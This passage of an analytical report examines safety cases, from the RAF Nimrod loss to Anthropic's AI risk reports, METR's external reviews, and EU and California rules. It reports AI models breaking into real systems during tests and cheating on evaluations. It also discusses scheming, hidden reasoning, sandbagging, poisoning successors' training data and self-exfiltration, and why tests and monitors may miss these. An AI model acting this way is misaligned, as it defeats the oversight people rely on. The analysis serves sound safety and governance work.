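A team that has already decided to release a model can fill in every row of such a table. The best-known warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examines why the safety case did not prevent the accident.

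*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a project-management training firm's republication of the executive summary, reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then classified H73 as "Tolerable". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

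In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave added that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that the equipment was safe instead of to find out how it might not be. An earlier inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard that railway auditors, too, tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what happened in practice.

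The Nimrod's record was full of errors, but it contained enough information to stop the process. Anyone who had looked up H73 would have found it unresolved. The assessment should also have been reopened after a hot-air duct of the kind involved in the later fire ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which the review describes as a missed "wake up call". A better notation would not have helped people who did not read the reports or respond to the rupture.

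### Arguments written to reach an answer

Haddon-Cave warned that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the goal at the top of the diagram is that the system is safe and the people drawing it then look for support. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to emphasise managing risk rather than presuming safety. According to DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation, his review led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. But Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases. A new name would do little to restrain a team that has already decided the system is safe.

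Starting the safety case earlier may help more. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and only report that the developer tested it and found no problem. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests only confirm this. A team that starts its safety case before training can still change the training data or the design if the argument fails, but one that starts a month before launch can do little except improve the argument.

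Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk during development. Their reply fairly describes good engineering practice, but Greenblatt's criticism still applies to a company that writes its safety case at the end of development.

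Adversarial review is the most direct remedy. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a countercase, which is a full argument that the top claim is false. In the hospital example, its author would use the same evidence to argue that the risk is above 1%. She might point to the four earlier models whose safeguards failed, the likelihood that criminals will apply more than once, and the specialist who said 30%. If her case is about as convincing as the team's, the evidence does not support the release, even if the team's argument tree is well organized.

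Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case and drew general advice from it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They recommend that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, and that they work out for themselves how it could cause harm before they read the developer's account, so that the developer's choices do not limit what they consider. The review took six people about one day a week for three months, so a developer that plans to launch in two weeks would have to involve reviewers well before its own case is complete.

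Gohar and colleagues warn that a team can also manipulate the list of objections through "defeater hacking", filling the record with minor objections that it can easily answer and leaving out the serious ones. An auditor can check whether any objection led the team to change the system, the argument or the estimate. If the team lists 200 objections and refutes them all without changing any of these, it probably chose them to look thorough.

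### Paperwork in place of thought

A long safety case is no longer evidence that its authors understood the system, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. People could hardly have written one without that understanding, but an AI model can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company has thought through. The pressure to release quickly also leaves less time to notice this.

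They propose that the person who makes the decision should also sign a statement of what she understands. It covers the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. She has to be able to explain each of these, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters. In the hospital example, someone could ask the manager who approves the release what would happen to the estimate if the testers turned out to be unskilled. A manager who has understood the argument, and not just read the summary, will know without looking it up that the estimate doubles and reaches the limit.

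Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and found that the exercise improved both the system and the argument. They devised tests of understanding but have not tried them on anyone, so it is unclear whether the tests would expose a manager who had only rehearsed the answers. People could also end up signing the statement as a formality.

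Shorter records would help others check the reasoning. Despite the failure of the Nimrod's safety case, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted military safety cases to be succinct, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For an AI model, those people would be the engineers who run the monitoring systems and the staff who handle reports of misuse. They are the most likely to know if the vetting team is overworked, or if an alarm goes off so often that everybody ignores it.

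Some contributors will disagree with the conclusion, and the record should include their reasons. Gohar and colleagues recommend keeping all challenges and replies, because a rejected argument can be as informative as an accepted one. To protect privacy, they would record each contributor's expertise but not their name. Leaving out names should also make it easier for junior employees to object. Company lawyers may resist keeping such a record, since a written warning can later become evidence in court.

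A dissent is most useful when it includes a way to settle the disagreement. The specialist who gave 30% in the hospital example could propose letting the model, without its safeguards, attack a replica of a typical hospital network thirty times. If about nine attacks succeeded, the company would learn, before any criminal had tried, that its estimate was too low.

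## What have outside reviewers found in published AI risk reports?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of risk reports since October 2025. It has let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review several of them, usually with access to passages the public cannot see. In at least three of these reviews, METR criticized the evidence or the reasoning but still agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating.

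### From "very low" to "low"

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for requirements that Anthropic thought its safety policy might later impose. It considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning even when told to, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

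*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk, called the pilot the first document from a leading developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for loss of control. But two of the pilot's three arguments relied on the model's weaknesses, so they would stop holding as models improved. The argument about long tasks is not among the eight main claims that Anthropic made ten months later.

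In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader Risk Report on its systems as a whole. It rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers would reject, as "very low". In April it published an update for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models.

The April update relied heavily on testing. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a consistent hidden aim if Mythos Preview had been pursuing one. Suppose there was a 5% chance of such an aim before testing. If the tests would detect it 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 3.6%. A developer can estimate the detection rate by training models to misbehave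 and counting how many its testers catch, but a problem planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Anthropic's next full report, published on 14 August 2026, was 186 pages long and covered events up to 15 July. It raised the misalignment rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic also thought the evidence could still support "very low". Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the company's specific claims added up to "very low", and that it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown.

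The new rating therefore combines an estimate with a safety margin. Readers who see only the word "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks its models have become more dangerous or thinks it understands them less well. Lohn's three numbers would have shown the difference, because they separate the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and ignorance.

### Inside the August argument

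Anthropic defined the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. It then divided misalignment into three types. Some is already known. Some may be unknown but pervasive, which means that it affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations and ought to show up in tests. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, which means that it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type,

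risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating with eight claims.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities, such as hidden reasoning | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
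| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to be mitigated |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| 7 | The list of threats considered | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

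None of the eight claims contains a number, although the formula multiplies quantities. Suppose that unknown pervasive misalignment, if it existed, would lead to an attempted catastrophe 10% of the time. One reader could take Anthropic's "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards stop 70% of the harm. The risk is then 1% × 10% × 30%, or about 1 in 3,300. Another reader could equally take the same words to mean 10% and 50%, which gives 1 in 200.

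The third claim also depends on how its parts combine. Anthropic gives four reasons for it. Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely", experiments with adversarial training suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", the training methods also make it "somewhat unlikely", and the tests of the models make it "unlikely". Suppose that someone starts from even odds, that "unlikely" means 20% and that "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. If the four reasons are independent, the odds that the misalignment exists are

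1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36

or a probability of about 3%, which deserves the words "very unlikely". But if all four rely on the same ability to notice misalignment when it is there, they are closer to one reason than to four, and the answer stays near 20%.

The first of the eight claims, that the models have no strong covert capabilities, is especially important because Anthropic accepts that several others would fail if it were false. For example, if the risk is 1 in 10,000 without such capabilities and 1 in 100 with them, a 15% chance that the models have them raises the total risk to about 1 in 630. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the first claim is wrong. The tests behind the claim are hard to interpret, since a model that was good at concealment might also hide that skill from the tests.

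Mowshowitz accepts most of the eight claims for present models but rejects the sixth. If a model were pervasively misaligned without Anthropic knowing, the company's tests and monitoring would already have failed, so it would be odd to rely on them to limit the damage. Models of cyberattacks have the same problem, since the steps of an attack can succeed together. Mowshowitz adds that if the risk from deliberate engineering, the subject of the eighth claim, is "low", the overall risk can't be "very low", regardless of the other claims.

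The seventh claim rests on a list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, copying itself out of the company or undermining decisions in a major government. Mowshowitz objects that a company's handling of these eight dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones only if it built its defences without the eight in mind. The list also covers only intentional harm, so it leaves out an agent that does equally great damage through carelessness.

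Anthropic included Claude's review of the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude warned that the company may have trained its models towards the behaviour its tests look for, which would make good results less reassuring. The warning deserves attention because readers can check it against the company's account of its training. Claude's approval would have been almost worthless as evidence, since a model with hidden aims would also approve the assessment.

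### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also corrects an earlier rating. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap at the time and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low".

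A small gap in coverage matters most when the safeguard is strong. Suppose a filter cuts the risk from each conversation by a factor of 100, but 5% of conversations bypass it. The remaining risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6% of what it would be with no filter, which is six times what the company believes. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the real effect may have been much smaller. Anthropic's February assessment was still wrong about a basic fact, and correcting it required checking whether the filter was on rather than better reasoning.

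METR could not have been expected to find this, because its reviews were about sabotage, misalignment and automated research. They gave no assurance about chemical and biological weapons. A company can truthfully say that outsiders have reviewed its risk reports even if they examined only some sections.

### What METR read and what it objected to

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR received drafts with and without the redactions. Anthropic (2025) had removed text that could help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive text where it saw too little public benefit to justify disclosure. Anthropic asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. It finished the main draft in August 2025, edited it in response to the two reviews, and published both reviews with the report.

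The next review, in March 2026, covered the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR again had access to the unredacted text and other internal material. It agreed that the risk was very low and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but found some of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks.

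The weeks without serious trouble after launch were legitimate evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided on the release. It published the sabotage report only after the launch. A review at that stage can establish that the release has been reasonably safe so far, but that does not show the company had good grounds for it at the time. A few weeks without serious trouble are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes, though they help rule out a model that causes serious trouble as soon as many people use it.

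Anthropic changed its report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) first assessed the version of 11 February, then a new one received on 3 March, and expected the public text to be updated to match the second. It published its reviews of both, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what METR thought of the original, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had quietly corrected the report before METR approved it.

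In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report had not adequately supported its rating of the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development as very low. This was METR's harshest published verdict. METR had the report, five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Much of the argument rested on a survey of how the company's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work.

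Suppose a company asked twenty employees whether its model could replace a junior researcher, and nineteen said no and one did not answer. Reporting this as twenty noes would hardly change anyone's estimate, because even twenty noes would be compatible with up to 15% of all employees thinking yes. The survey's serious weakness is that employees who use the same model at the same company could all be wrong in the same way. The miscount is still worth reporting, because only someone with the raw answers can find it, and it may mean that nobody inside the company had checked them.

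METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field since its release. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, which METR assessed in an updated review.

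A lighter review followed on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. Reviewers who see only a finished argument can check whether it is consistent and whether the conclusion follows, but not whether it omits an awkward test result or whether a filter was off.

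### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates the company's own progress. Cotra (2026) summarises the two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The models' overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

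In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

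METR saw the private report during a much deeper investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent eleven weeks between August and October studying performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about fifteen people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

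The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3. If we treat that as a 90% interval, symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 48%. A company that has to answer yes or no could defend either answer, so readers need to know how close the decision was.

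Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold could also depend on how readers interpret the wording of the second condition. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold if AI need only be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI must account for all of it.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, thought the threshold had been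 crossed. She notes that, in a filing with the US securities regulator that same week, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic had also revised the definition of this threshold since its previous Risk Report. The new wording is more specific, which helps reviewers, but a limit protects outsiders less if the developer can redefine it when a model gets close. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants them to need a much stronger justification for changing the rules when an event that would trigger them is near.

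### Reviews of other developers

METR's work with OpenAI has mostly taken a different form. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested the model itself and drew its own conclusions about the risk of losing control of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI program to check the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The program helped establish that this was unlikely, and caught the model cheating in many of the tests. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about factors that could have made the results misleading. METR (2025) also published an evaluation and risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November, and METR (2026) lists one of GPT-5.6 Sol.

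Here the outsider builds the argument and the developer supplies facts for it. The developer's choice of scenarios has less influence on the conclusion, and the results can arrive before the release. But METR has to take some of the facts on trust. If OpenAI had given a wrong answer on the checklist in good faith, METR's tests of the model would probably not have revealed it. Anthropic would have given such an answer if someone had asked whether its biological filters covered all conversations.

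METR has also tried assessing whole companies. Its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered the four weeks to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating outside the companies' control. This approach suits models that a company uses internally for months before releasing them, or never releases, such as the "Model 2" that Anthropic disclosed in August. It also lets an evaluator ask competitors the same questions, which no developer can do in a report about itself. METR said that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld information that mattered to the report's conclusions.

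Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case has a narrower aim than Anthropic's reports. It is meant to show that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge, well enough to cause severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, a team of six part-time reviewers, assessed this argument, and their advice on adversarial review came out of that work. Bloomfield also co-developed Assurance 2.0.

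An argument that a model is unable to scheme is easier to test than one about its motives, because testers can set tasks that a schemer would have to complete and see whether the model fails. But this argument fails once a new model passes the tests, so a developer needs another argument ready by then. It also covers only harm that requires deception. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins it disclosed in 2026, so even proof that its models could not scheme would not have ruled them out.

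### Faulting an argument without correcting the number

The May review shows most clearly what an audit can and cannot establish. METR identified a miscounted answer, a weak survey and a missing scenario, and whether these findings are correct does not depend on the true risk. But it could not calculate what the probability should have been. An argument that the risk is "very low" can fail even if the risk is in fact very low.

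When METR agrees with a developer's risk rating, it is making a second judgement from largely the same evidence. METR and the developer may also mean different things by the same rating, since "very low" can cover very different probabilities. If both published a number, even a rough one, readers could at least see whether they had the same level of risk in mind.

Preparing for an audit can also turn up facts before the auditor reaches any conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing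 else as serious.

### Evidence the public cannot see

For the November investigation, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help other developers move faster. This concern is serious, since a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help competitors do the same and so add to the risk under investigation. But the redactions would also suit a company that wants to protect its lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive lay behind a given deletion.

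METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly addresses this concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether any depended significantly on redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they would not have known if Anthropic had instead given METR less information.

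Readers of the redacted report still can't check the reasoning. Cotra points out that the deleted passages include METR's grounds for attributing most of the present acceleration to AI, and the threshold's second condition depends on that attribution. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public therefore needs at least two groups of experts to see it, though one honest reviewer might be enough for a single measurement. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but thought that Congress should demand the full version.

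A developer's right to block publication of a review does more damage than a right to redact it. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the two least favourable. Readers see eight fairly favourable ones, each with a truthful statement that the developer changed nothing, and cannot know that the other two exist. Anthropic had the right to block the October 2026 misalignment review but did not use it.

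By then Anthropic had announced different terms for the future, saying on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. For readers, the loss of the veto may matter more than the extra access, because it makes METR's silence easier to interpret.

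### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff and millions of users. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

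Another complaint concerns METR's financial ties. METR refuses cash from AI companies but confirms that they have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges considers this a form of payment worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to the company's president and co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025. None of this shows that METR altered a finding, and an evaluator has to use a model heavily to test it. But auditors in other fields have to avoid such ties because outsiders can rarely prove that a particular judgement was biased.

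Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) replies that evaluators need expertise in advanced models, including how tests of them can mislead, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Because Anthropic cannot publish everything, it gives evaluators deep access and has them report their evidence and conclusions. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A large accounting firm would satisfy Gyges on independence more easily than METR does, but few such firms could have noticed that a survey question missed the effect of partial automation.

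METR's ties to Anthropic give readers more reason to doubt its endorsements than its criticism. Suppose METR would endorse a "low" rating 90% of the time if the rating were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. An endorsement would then triple the odds that the rating is right. If friendship and the wish to keep its access raised the 30% to 60%, an endorsement would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Bias in Anthropic's favour can't explain METR's criticism in May.

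It is harder to tell whether METR's November finding suited Anthropic. It was unwelcome in one respect, because Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below the threshold. But it also supported the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been warning since September that AI was speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, though a critic could suspect them of looking for it because they feared it.

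The larger weakness is that Anthropic decides how much review happens. Its policy is to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order a review of a risk report, but it had not ordered one for the August report when it came out. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, but in October and November, when the models it was judging were already three months old.

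Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second group can run METR's tests on the same model and get the same results, readers no longer have to judge METR's personal ties. But repeating tests would not verify the interviews and confidential records behind the November report, which another evaluator could check only if Anthropic gave it access.

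## What does the law require developers to assess, record and disclose?

Anthropic chose to publish long risk reports and let METR review them. Laws now also require large developers to assess severe risks and disclose some of what they find. The EU's and California's rules are already in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These companies must test their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

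The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a proposal to delay the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems does not directly affect these powers.

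The details are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, and a company that does not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55.

A signatory must examine four risks and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios, models the paths to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It can give the estimate in words. The Code's examples of acceptable estimates include a score of "moderate" and a grid entry of "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The Code does not define "unlikely", and the IPCC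 and US intelligence agencies use the word for different probability ranges.

The estimate may also have little influence on the release decision. For the four named risks, the developer must set measurable tiers defined by what a model can do. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. The developer must consider its risk analysis when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give it.

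The developer must then allow a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to requiring calibration. A developer whose past estimates were five times too low would have a reason to multiply the next one by five, much as Benjamin and colleagues proposed for new spacecraft. However, the Code does not require anyone to score past estimates, and a developer can't score an estimate of "moderate" risk.

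Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This forecast should be easier to check, because if the signatory gives a range of dates, the AI Office can later see whether the model arrived within that range. A series of such forecasts would show whether the signatory tends to underestimate its progress.

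### What the AI Office receives

By the time it releases a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the signatory has sent an interim version and the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith. In the report, the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable, which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, and how it made the decision to proceed. It also includes the assumptions about how people will use the model, the results of the risk modelling and all relevant test results.

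The developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office has the right to ask for more. Five samples show what a test was like, but they are a weak check on its results. If the model cheated in 10% of its runs, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five samples would show it, compared with 99.5% for fifty samples.

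A developer must update the report when one of the listed conditions occurs, when the model or its uses change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss that undermines the report's reasoning. It must generally also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Each update needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why. These rules resemble an assumption register with triggers and an expiry date.

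Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. These evaluators test the model's capabilities and behaviour, but the Code does not specifically require them to review the developer's argument about risk, as METR did for Anthropic. They might therefore never see a miscounted survey answer or an unjustified step in the reasoning.

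The developer must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. It must also record its key decisions and its reasons for choosing a particular method, but the Code sets no minimum period for keeping these records. In the hospital example, an auditor who arrived eight years after release could insist on seeing how the twelve testers had worked, but might not find out why the team had overruled the specialist who gave 30%.

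### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

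California's definition is more precise than the EU's definition of systemic risk, but it leaves out some serious harms. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, and none of them would count. A cyberattack directed by criminals at every step would probably not count either, because the model would not be acting without human oversight. The nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled involve human attackers using AI, so much of that work may fall outside California's definition, although it is central to the EU's Code.

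The Act also sets no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk, so it is unclear whether a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion loss would be material.

Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. These include the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, their use of outside assessors, and the risks from models they use internally. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outsiders were involved. A developer that involved no outsiders could apparently comply by saying so. No provision requires developers to give a probability.

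A developer must follow its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives the developer a reason to promise little. The Attorney General can compare a promise never to release a model with an estimated risk above 1 in 1,000 with the estimate itself, but a violation of a promise to "weigh risks carefully" is nearly impossible to prove. The maximum penalty for each violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have to publish a framework.

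California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The rule is probably easier to enforce against factual claims than against conclusions about risk. If a company says its filters cover every conversation when they don't cover contractors, investigators can show that the statement is false, and the dispute would then be about whether the company should have checked. It would be much harder to prove that "very low risk" was false, since nobody can observe the true probability.

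The public sees the framework and the summaries, from which the developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed material for five years. These duties apply only to material removed from the document, so a developer could publish a two-page summary with nothing redacted, and SB 53 would not require it to keep the spreadsheet behind that summary. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and those summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

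### New York

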